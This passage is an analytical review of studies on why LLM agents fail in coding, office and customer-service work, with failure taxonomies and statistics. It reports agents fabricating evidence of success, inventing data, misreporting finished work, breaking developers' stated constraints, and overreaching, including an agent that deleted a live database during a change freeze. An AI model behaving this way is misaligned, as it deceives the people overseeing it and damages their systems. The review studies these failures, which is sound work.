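System failure accounts for a notable share of failures only in Flash, where it caused 6 of 42. Flash queries live production services, and in one run a query failed because of an endpoint problem. The shop in τ-bench is a simulation, so much less can break. Magentic-One works on the open web, and safety policies, login pages, CAPTCHAs and similar barriers stopped 9 of its 44 runs. Counting these barriers as environmental failures raises the environment's share for Magentic-One from 2% to 23%.

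All these percentages come from a few dozen runs per set. For the 13 of 39 in τ-bench, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 49%. The difference between 33.3% and zero is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table could be.

### When a command-line run is lost

Zhao and colleagues studied one kind of work on a much larger scale, using tasks from Terminal-Bench. They paired each of seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder) with each of three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). They excluded runs that ended abnormally and tasks that some of the 21 combinations had not completed, which left 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks.

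For each failed run, the annotators recorded up to three points in time:

- The decisive error, which settles the outcome, need not be the first error in the run.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never gets back on course.
- The first observable sign is the first thing in the trace that reveals the failure, such as an error message or a failed check. Some runs have none.

In the run where the agent built a website in the wrong directory, the decisive error came at step 2, lock-in at step 6 and the first sign at step 23. Across all failed runs, the median step is about 7 for the decisive error, 12 for lock-in and 16 for the first sign. The first sign may also come before lock-in, which gives the agent a chance to act on it.

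The median time between a decisive error and lock-in is only one step, even though the median lock-in step is five steps after the median decisive-error step. The two figures can differ because the median of the gaps need not equal the gap between the medians. Suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 20, and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 21 respectively. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are nine steps, one step and one step, so the median gap is one step. In the real data, 39% of decisive errors left no time for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

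The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to look for errors early. But the error seems early partly because many agents continue long after lock-in, which makes the whole run longer.

In a test of whether these failures can be caught as they happen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of each of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and judged whether the run was already past lock-in. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that were past lock-in. It caught 18.2% of them when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the detection rate from 3% to 22%, since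 such a run can look entirely normal to a model that doesn't know the requirements.

### What triggers the decisive error

Each decisive error has one root cause, chosen from nine types in three groups.

| Group | Type | What happens | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | The agent acts on an assumption it has not verified | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect | The agent ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
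| Epistemic | Output misreading | The agent misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal | The agent continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | The agent acts before basic verification | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap | The agent lacks knowledge of the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
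| Competence | Capability limitation | The agent chooses a reasonable strategy but cannot carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Something external stops the agent | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | The error fits none of the other types | 0.6% |

"Epistemic" here means that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information it could have used to avoid the error. This group accounts for 57.9% of failed runs, compared with 32.8% for competence and 9.4% for environment. (The environment group includes the 0.6% that fit no type, so external blockers alone account for 8.8%.)

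One agent had to create a shared directory at a particular location. It began its command with "sudo", which requests administrator rights, and the system reported that there was no such program. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then set up the directory with the right access rules but in the wrong place, inside the administrator's home directory. This suggests that it already had administrator rights, which it could have checked with a single command.

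Zhao and colleagues conclude that coding agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they are unable to solve the task, and the labels support this. Better models should still help, because a more capable model would presumably check more of its assumptions and misread fewer messages, which would reduce its epistemic errors along with its knowledge gaps.

The groups also do not match the five candidate causes well. "Specification neglect" covers both an agent that forgets a requirement, which is lost context, and one that disregards it. The label applies to 14.9% of failures, and lost context could account for any share of them. Underspecified instructions have no label. If a task does not say where to save a file, as in the Terminal-Bench audit that Anthropic describes, an agent that guesses wrongly has acted on an unverified assumption. An annotator could reasonably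 label this failure "false premise", and the figures would then not show that the task was at fault.

The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the root cause and at least 0.94 for the three points in time. But both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement.

### Guessing instead of looking

Unverified assumptions are just as prominent in ordinary office work with files and databases. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) on each of ten tasks. Roig describes four recurring patterns but does not report each one's share of the failures.

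One error is acting without checking, such as guessing table names in a database query when a tool could list the real ones. Another is excessive helpfulness. When the company named in a request was not in the database, some agents picked one with a similar name and answered about that company instead.

Agents also tended to use irrelevant data because it was there. In a database task with unneeded tables, DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models, failed this way in 10 of 30 runs. Finally, agents could become incoherent under load. On a task with several data files, Llama 4 Maverick failed 28 of 30 runs, and in 14 of them it produced repetitive, incoherent text while trying to fix its code.

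The first pattern has some support beyond the labels. Granite 4 Small solved one database task in 13 of 30 runs, and it always began by guessing the names. In another version of the task, the instructions included looking up the database's structure first, and the model succeeded in all 30 runs. Most of the original failures seem to have come from not looking up the structure, since the model could write the query once it knew the names. A change in the instructions fixed a failure that most annotators would have attributed to the agent.

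### What agents do after the error

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%). Among runs with a signal, the agent responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The paper concludes that recovery depends on whether the agent acts on the signal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the failed runs, because an agent in a successful run can respond at any point, while an agent in a failed run has only until lock-in, which often comes within a step of the decisive error. This difference in time may explain some of the 55-point gap.

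Only 18% of agents stopped soon after lock-in. The table shows the main behaviour in the rest of each failed run and that behaviour's share of all steps agents took after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
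| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent can repeat the same error many times. In one of Roig's traces, Granite 4 Small left out the closing bracket of a tool call. It received an error message that the request was not valid, then tried 19 more times without adding the bracket.

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs in which it was not the main behaviour. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a reaction to failure rather than its cause. Roig describes an agent that could not get its code to work, said it would proceed with a "hypothetical example", and wrote an invented customer count and average age into the answer file. Someone who read only the last few steps might blame such a failure on hallucination, although the agent had gone wrong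 much earlier.

Roig also argues that the ability to recover from errors predicts success better than getting things right the first time. This agrees with the command-line results, but qualitative ratings of three models are thin evidence for a claim about prediction.

Recovery may be hard partly because the agent's failed attempts stay in its context. Hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence for this. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) instead reports an experiment in which adding failed actions and their error messages to an agent's history reduced its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length. The effect is small, so most failed recoveries must have other causes, such as a wrong diagnosis.

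### Differences between models and harnesses

The 21 combinations of model and harness in the command-line study passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 40% with Terminus2 but 19% with MiniSWE, the lowest rate of any combination. That difference of 21 percentage points is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in any one harness. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder each did about equally well in all three harnesses.

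Epistemic errors were the largest group in every combination of model and harness. Their share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder with OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 with Terminus2. The share for Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands was 57%, so the harness may affect why an agent fails as well as how often. Each combination averages only about 56 failed runs, so differences of about ten points could easily be due to chance.

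Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found a smaller role for the harness in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Pass rates ranged from 4.3% to 21.1% across models using the same harness. Across harnesses, they varied by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness. This ratio depends on what they compared, because including weak models widens the range of pass rates across models. The seven models in the command-line study were closer in ability.

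### Causes in a newer model

*Agents' Last Exam* also has failure labels for a stronger model than any in the studies above. Specialists in 55 fields contributed tasks from their own work, such as processing financial filings or programming a milling machine. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. This combination fully solved 13.2% of the public tasks. (The benchmark also includes the later models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but the failure analysis does not.)

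Language models assigned all the labels. OpenAI's Codex read the logs and score of each failed run and summarized what the agent had done right and wrong. Sun and colleagues instructed it not to read the full transcript, to limit the cost. GPT-4o then chose a label from the summary. Sun and colleagues do not describe comparing these labels with human ones, and they did not ask the models for the earliest unrecovered error, so the results are only roughly comparable with those of the other studies.

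Errors of approach made up 47% of the failures (30% wrong strategy, 17% work abandoned or left incomplete). Errors of understanding made up 31% (25% gaps in specialist knowledge, 6% invented data or results). Errors of execution made up the remaining 22% (10% output in the wrong form, 8% bugs, 4% trouble with graphical interfaces). These figures exclude runs that ran out of time or computing resources.

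Sun and colleagues add the understanding and approach categories together, get roughly three quarters, and conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge. Their definitions do not support this. They told GPT-4o to choose "domain knowledge gap" whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake, and even under this generous rule it chose that label in only a quarter of cases. "Wrong strategy" was for errors that ignorance of the field did not explain.

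In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent lacked an ability or didn't use it. In one task, an agent had to look at nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked the abnormality correctly. It examined a few of the images in detail, judged the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb, and scored a third of the available points. It may not have known how to read the images, or it may have known how and not done it. A reader probably couldn't tell which from a summary of the log.

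GPT-4o also had no label for a vague request or a forgotten instruction. Vague requests should be rare, because the benchmark's reviewers checked that each task gave enough context. But an agent can forget an instruction in any long task, and that failure would probably appear under "wrong strategy", which includes breaking an explicit constraint.

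## What do developers correct when they use coding agents?

When developers work with coding agents, they give instructions piece by piece and complain when they dislike the result. Their chats therefore contain evidence about vague requests and misread intent that few benchmarks provide. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 code repositories and catalogued the developers' objections.

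Developers saved 14,789 of the sessions as text files with a tool called SpecStory and published them on GitHub along with their code. The team downloaded all it could find on 30 April 2026, and the oldest date from September 2024. The other 5,785 sessions date from January to April 2026 and come from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that developers agreed to log publicly with a tool called Entire.io. About 60% of all the sessions took place inside a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

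### From complaints to episodes

Tang and colleagues count a "misalignment" only if the agent departed from what the developer asked for or evidently meant, and the developer objected in a later message. They don't count mistakes the developer never noticed or edits the developer undid without comment.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It wrote up each episode with supporting quotations. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported the claim and rejected almost half of the episodes, keeping 16,118 of 29,896. In over a third of the rejected episodes, the model had claimed that the agent didn't do something, but the agent may have done it through tool calls missing from the log. In many others, the model had criticised behaviour that the developer never complained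 about.

Two annotators then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. For 30 sessions, they also rated how completely the method had captured the valid episodes, and the average was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

GPT-5.4 also assigned the labels. Two researchers agreed on labels for 100 episodes, and the model's labels matched theirs on the symptom in 84% of cases, the cause in 72% and the severity of the damage in 64%.

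### The symptoms and causes

The first table shows the form that the failures took, as a percentage of episodes.

| Symptom | What happens | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | The agent breaks a rule that the developer stated | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread developer intent | The agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
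| Inaccurate self-reporting | The agent misreports the state of its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Faulty implementation | The agent attempts the right thing but writes incorrect code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Wrong project diagnosis | The agent misreads the code or the technical problem | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Self-initiated overreach | The agent does things that nobody asked for | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
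| Operational execution error | The agent issues a malformed command or tool call | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |
| Other | None of the above fits | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The second table shows the causes, again as a percentage of episodes.

| Cause | What it means | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent does not follow a clear instruction, for no more specific reason | 36.49 | 29.96 | 48.50 |
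| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85 | 28.97 | 22.94 |
| Underspecified instruction | The request is ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.36 | 17.65 | 11.15 |
| Premature action | The agent acts before it has looked at enough of the project | 11.11 | 11.94 | 9.58 |
| Scope overreach | The agent knows what the developer asked for and does more | 9.47 | 10.65 | 7.29 |
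| Context loss | The agent does not carry earlier information forward | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
| Default-driven override | The agent's usual habits win over a stated preference | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.10 |

The columns add up to more than 100 because about 30% of episodes have more than one symptom, and 6% have two causes.

The largest cause, "instruction-following failure", explains less than its size suggests because it is a residual category. It covers cases where the agent disregarded a clear instruction and neither ambiguity, lost context, overreach nor habit explains why. It accounts for 73.68% of the constraint violations, but saying that an agent broke a rule because it failed to follow an instruction nearly restates the violation. Tang and colleagues report direct evidence in the log for 94.18% of these attributions. That evidence can show that the developer gave a clear instruction and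 the agent did not follow it, but the reason remains unknown.

This matters for lost context, which has a share of only 4.30%. Typically, the agent goes back to an interface style the developer had already replaced, or deletes a file the developer had asked it to keep. Under the codebook, the label applies whether or not the agent forgot. Read literally, the definition could cover many breaches of standing rules that GPT-5.4 labelled as instruction-following failures, so 4.30% may well be too low.

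The judge could not determine a cause in more than a quarter of episodes. The share rises to about half for faulty implementations and false reports, which often depend on project state that the log does not include. Among the episodes with an identified cause, instruction-following failure accounts for 50%, underspecified instructions for 21% and lost context for 6%.

### Misread requests and ignored instructions

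One developer, working on a page of trending memes, asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed to add pagination but built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the reader moves down the page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that they didn't need to because the page had infinite scroll. This episode is labeled as misread intent caused by an underspecified instruction. The request left two designs open, and the agent picked a plausible one that the developer did not seem to want.

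In a constraint violation, the agent goes against an instruction the developer has already made clear. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to let a column accept empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. A clarifying question could have settled what pagination meant, but it would not have helped in these cases.

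Underspecified instructions account for 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, so most misreadings have another recorded cause or none that the judge could determine. For instance, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format of the slides, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. The question was clear, and the recorded cause is scope overreach. Roughly 12% of all episodes involve both a misreading and an underspecified request. Using the 26.95% figure for misread intent to measure vague requests would overstate the problem, since the figure for underspecified instructions is 15.36%.

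False reports also tend to concern clear requests. One developer asked an agent to check every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent announced that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed with an error because the database lacked a required column. In 27.56% of the false reports, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, typically by falsely reporting that it had met a condition.

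### Editors and the command line

Constraint violations make up nearly half of the command-line episodes and about a third of those in editors, while the share involving faulty code is almost three times as large in editors. But editor sessions have more episodes per developer message (0.132, compared with 0.051 on the command line), so there are roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Command-line agents therefore do not seem to break rules more often per message. Constraint violations make up a larger share of their episodes because the other failures decrease even more between editors and the command line.

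Tang and colleagues link the contrast to how developers work, collaborating closely with an agent in an editor and delegating larger jobs on the command line. That is plausible, but the contrast could also arise because a command-line agent does more work per message, or because the two groups used different agents for different tasks. Mixing two datasets does not explain the contrast in symptoms, since constraint violations still make up 44.75% of command-line episodes within the SpecStory sessions alone.

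### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent damaged nothing and the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to undo, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed the existing user accounts, then proposed further changes that would have deleted them again. The exact number of such cases is uncertain because the judge gets severity right only 64% of the time.

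Damage caused by command-line agents extended beyond the code they were working on more often than damage caused by editor-based agents. It affected the wider project, including its version history, in 31.03% of cases and external systems in 7.82%, compared with 12.70% and 1.60% for editor-based agents.

Only 9.33% of episodes have a visible resolution, since developers tend to report failures but not mention when they are fixed. Of these resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% when the developer took over, and 2.99% when the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues infer that safety currently depends on developers monitoring the agents. Perhaps it does, but the study's design almost guarantees a low share of self-corrections, because a mistake that the agent fixes before the developer complains never counts as an episode.

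### Persistence and trends

Misalignment tends to recur within a repository. The probability that a session has at least one episode of misalignment is 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not. An unsolved problem may carry over, but some projects are harder and some developers complain more, which would produce the same pattern.

Malformed commands are the problem that most clearly carries over from one session to the next. Among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had episodes, they recurred about four times as often as expected by chance. For example, one agent joined its commands with a symbol that works in the Bash shell but not in the developer's version of PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. An agent is likely to repeat this mistake in later sessions unless somebody tells it which shell it is using.

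The fitted trend line for episodes per developer message fell by about 0.12 between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of this drop must be due to the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the average by only about 0.08, so agents probably did improve.

The mix of failures also changed, with wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code making up a smaller share, and constraint violations and false reports a larger one. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because model developers find it easier to reward code that passes tests than to reward obedience to a stated preference or an honest report. The share of constraint violations rose significantly both in editors and on the command line. The increase for false reports is significant only when the two are combined, and may be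 mostly due to the growth of command-line sessions, where false reports are more common. Because the total number of failures was shrinking, a larger share of constraint violations does not necessarily mean that agents break more rules than they used to.

### Half of all prompts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that supplied most of Tang's command-line sessions. Its measures are broader than misalignment and cover how well each session went and how often the user resisted what the agent was doing.

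Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. In the first release, from April 2026, 90% of almost 6,000 sessions scored at least 50. A score of 50 requires meaningful progress but allows a known defect or an unfinished part. The ratings are rough, since two people who scored the same sessions agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement).

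Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings, which ranged from 2 to 15, and two patterns stood out. In some sessions, the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. In others, the agent did work unrelated to the request. One session scored 10 because the agent kept adjusting the wrong setting of an animation, despite the user's corrections. The interrupted sessions are harder to interpret, since a user may stop an agent because it has gone wrong or because something else has come up.

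By September 2026, the dataset had more than tripled in size. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back or, less often, interrupted the agent in 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. More questions would presumably prevent some of the misreadings that come from vague requests, but they would also interrupt developers whose requests were already clear.

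Baumann and colleagues' pushback rate of nearly one half is much higher than the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies share many sessions. Most of the gap probably comes from their definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as pushback, so a user who writes "on second thought, skip the tests" is counted even if the agent did nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues require a departure from the developer's wishes, may combine several complaints into one episode, and discard any episode without solid evidence. Baumann and colleagues also used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify pushback, and it matched human labels on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. Their rate therefore measures how often users steer the agent, and only some of that steering corrects a failure.

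Definitions matter just as much for false reports. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang's label for false reports applies to 26.66% of command-line episodes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts episodes, and Tang's label also covers honest mistakes, such as reporting that an upload worked when it had failed.

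### What developers fix without comment

Developers correct a lot without saying so. In the September release of SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the version the developer saved, up from 44.3% in April. Developers deleted or rewrote much of the rest. Some of it was only a draft, but some must have been wrong, and a developer who deletes a faulty line by hand leaves no complaint for Tang and colleagues to find. They acknowledge that this affects some symptoms more than others. A developer has to send a message to stop an agent that keeps ignoring a rule, but may find it quicker to fix a small bug than to describe it. The 17.82% for faulty implementation is therefore more likely to be an underestimate than the 38.33% for constraint violations.

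SWE-chat also lacks sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output, because Entire.io publishes logs along with saved code. Baumann and colleagues expect this to inflate their success ratings. Some evidence suggests that users who give no feedback have much the same problems as those who do. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Few users rated their sessions, but the unrated sessions had similar patterns of agent failure to the rated ones.

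In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often users give no sign that a chatbot has failed. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. But most of the conversations consisted of a single request and reply, so the user had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations with a failure, the figure was 50%. Even at that rate, counting only the failures that users point out would miss at least half of them, although nobody knows whether the rate applies to developers, who find out quickly when code doesn't run.

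Tang's codebook also has no category for causes outside the conversation, in the agent's environment. The PowerShell error, for example, counts as the agent's habits overriding the developer's context. If a service went down or a tool changed without notice, the judge would have to blame the agent or choose "cannot determine". If the developer did not blame the agent, there might be no episode to judge. The study therefore does not measure how often environmental changes make coding agents fail, and the absence of such failures from its tables is not evidence that they are rare.

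### Outside coding

Researchers have published much less about agents in other kinds of work, and the largest study concerns a chatbot. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, sampled over two weeks in April and May 2026, and left out Anthropic's agent products. A language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only aggregated results, to protect users' privacy.

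They looked for "friction", meaning anything that slows the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Underspecified requests alone caused the friction in 18.8% of these conversations, and the model alone caused it in 38.6%, mostly because of its limited capabilities. In another 42.0%, an underspecified request led the model to misinterpret the user. Underspecified requests therefore contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction, four times their share of Tang's episodes.

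The two figures measure different things. Friction includes exchanges in which the model asks what the user meant and gets an answer, which Tang and colleagues would not count as a failure. A coding agent can also resolve some ambiguities by reading the project, while a chatbot has little information beyond what the user supplies. Shao and colleagues tested each of their labels on ten conversations, which they also used to refine the instructions for the labelling model. The 61% is good reason to think vague requests often cause trouble in chat, but the exact number deserves little weight.

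A much smaller study had better information about what users wanted. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), annotators read 194 conversations along with each user's note on the outcome. They found failures in 45. The most common type was "misinterpretation and reframing" (15 cases), ahead of factual errors (7). Many of the failures were apparent only with the note, because the answer looked reasonable but missed the user's goal.

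Customer-service agents are closer to the agents in this report because they look up orders and issue refunds. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examines customer service at Keeta, a food-delivery service that operates in seven regions. A language model inspects the conversations around the clock without being told which model produced them, and a separate reviewer must confirm each failure. To find the cause, the team replays the conversation where possible, changing only the model, only the written policy or only the tools. Unlike reading a log, this tests whether the part that was changed caused the failure.

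Unlike Tang's codebook, the categories also distinguish faults in the model's behaviour from a wrong or ambiguous policy, a defect in the tools or harness, a mistake by the inspector, and an infrastructure problem such as a timeout. Jiang and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that claimed to have contacted a courier when it had not, and another that used the missing-item procedure when the whole order had failed to arrive.

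The main result is a failure rate, which does not show how common each cause is. Inspectors confirmed failures in 4.60% of simulated conversations with GPT-5.4. For the company's own model, the rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training on its mistakes. Because a conversation counts as a failure only after review, the true rates could be higher.

*PRISM* (2026), an evaluation of 35 companies' conversational agents, attributes most of the production failures it found to four ways agents depart from a procedure. An agent may skip a required tool call, such as an identity check, break an explicit rule, take steps in the wrong order, or jump to the end, for instance by transferring the customer to a person before trying the self-service options. In all four, the agent has the knowledge it needs but does not follow its instructions, much as in the constraint violations that developers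 complain about.

Public incident reports cover more kinds of work, but they are a poor guide to how often failures occur. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 failure modes from 695 incidents in two public databases. Two researchers independently screened 50 candidates for inclusion and agreed with a kappa of 0.85. In one well-known case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrote that it had acted without permission. Tang and colleagues would call this a constraint violation, the most common symptom in their data. The case made the news because of the scale of the damage, but damage that was hard to reverse occurred in only about one in 1,500 episodes in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied.

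## How many failures come from the environment and infrastructure?

Most published studies attribute a small share of failures to the environment. Zhao and colleagues attribute 8.8% of failed command-line runs to an external blocker, and Barke and colleagues found "system failure" to be the critical error in 0% to 14.3% of runs, depending on the set. But many runs that break for outside reasons never reach the annotators, and in others the failure looks like the agent's mistake.

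### Four meanings of "environment"

The word can refer to at least four kinds of trouble, which need different repairs.

| Trouble | Example from the online shop | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool or data source | The cancellation tool starts to expect a list position in place of an order number | Update the agent's description of the tool |
| Outage or timeout | The order database does not respond | Try again later |
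| Block by a safety filter or access rule | A filter rejects the customer's message, or a courier's website demands a login | Obtain access or use another source |
| Fault in the harness or deployment platform | The server restarts and the agent loses the conversation | Store the conversation outside the server's memory |

Only changed tools and outages clearly count as environmental change. A login page was usually already there, so the agent's developers could have expected it. A harness fault occurs in the agent's own software, although the model can't control it.

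Barke and colleagues label outages "system failure" and blocks "guardrails triggered", but they have no label for a changed tool or a harness fault. MAST has no equivalent of either label. Their automatic classifier gave 7.6% of 1,022 MAST traces a label that MAST lacks. This figure is a very rough guide to what MAST misses, because some of those labels concern malformed tool calls or impossible requests, and the classifier picks the right category only about 59% of the time on their held-out runs.

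### Runs that never reach the annotators

Zhao and colleagues planned to run each of 240 tasks once with each of 21 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 5,040 command-line runs. Of these, 1,197 (24%) ended abnormally or did not complete, mainly because of infrastructure and harness conditions. The researchers excluded these runs because an incomplete trace cannot show how an agent's error develops. Excluding them is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes many infrastructure failures before anyone assigns a cause.

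They kept only the 89 tasks with a nearly full set of runs, which removed another 2,049 completed runs. This probably also favoured tasks that put little strain on the infrastructure, since a task that often crashed was more likely to be excluded.

Counting all 1,197 excluded abnormal runs as environmental failures would raise the environment's share of failures from 8.8% to roughly 38%. This estimate assumes that the 3,843 completed runs failed as often as those in the final dataset and that 8.8% of their failures were environmental, which gives about 2,540 failures, some 220 of them environmental. The true share is probably lower than 38%, because infrastructure was the main cause of the abnormal endings but not the only one. An agent can also crash its own run, for instance by using up the machine's memory.

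The annotators are less likely to have missed environmental failures in the runs they did read. In the early-detection test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 38% of environmental failures when it knew only the task's name, compared with 18.2% of all failures. A missing service is more likely than a false assumption to produce an error message.

### Where errors entered 95 failed runs

In November 2026, four researchers at Villanova University published *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a re-reading of 95 failed multi-agent runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the traces that the MAST team had labelled by hand. Their protocol has 38 fields for each run. The most important is the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure.

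A new instance of Claude annotated each run and had to point to a specific step or line for each event. A trial on 20 runs exposed 14 places where the protocol's vocabulary did not fit the traces, and the researchers revised it. They did not check the labels against a human annotator's, but they compared the origins with the steps that Who&When's human annotators had blamed. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs from that collection. Where they differed, the new origin was usually earlier.

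| Kind of origin | What happens | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | An agent chooses badly although it has adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | An agent asserts something it has not observed | 25 | 26% |
| Integration | An agent misreads or drops an observation | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents goes wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | A tool or its connection to the agent is faulty | 7 | 7% |
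| Specification | The task description is defective from the start | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system causes the fault | 1 | 1% |

Interface and environment problems together account for 8 of the 95 runs, but the boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, some agents lacked an access key for a mapping service and passed the tool a placeholder, "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY". This counts as fabrication under the protocol, although the missing key is also a fault in the agent's setup.

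Still, most of these agents had information that could have prevented the failure. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the planning agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the problem.

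### An answer that no agent wrote

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, the researchers repeatedly saw a content filter end the run. The planning agent would call a language model to update its record of progress, and the model provider's filter would reject the call. The agents then stopped, and the script running the experiment printed a "final answer" that none of them had produced.

The researchers then searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs for this crash, which required no annotator judgement. They found it in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%), and 25 of those 26 ended with an answer from the script. All 58 are Magentic-One runs. The crash did not appear in any of the other 126 runs, in which a different system assembled the agent team automatically.

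The human annotators in Who&When blamed an agent other than the planner, mostly the browsing agent, for 21 of the 25 scripted answers. Their labels may correctly identify an earlier mistake, but they don't record the crash. Who&When is also a test set for automatic diagnosis, so a method can score well on these runs by naming the browsing agent without ever mentioning the filter.

Barke and colleagues drew their 44 Magentic-One runs from the same 58, so at least 12 of the 44 contain the crash, and about 20 probably do. But they chose "guardrails triggered" as the critical error for only nine runs (20.5%), and that label also covers blocks by websites. So at least three runs, and probably more than ten, contain the crash but were given a different critical error.

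In one of these runs, the planning agent based its plans on a PDF file that it wrongly treated as already downloaded by another agent. At step 51, a safety-policy violation blocked the run, which ended with an unsupported final answer. Barke and colleagues label the critical error "invention of new information" because the imaginary download came first and the agents never recovered from it. They count their automatic classifier's label, "guardrails triggered", as a mistake.

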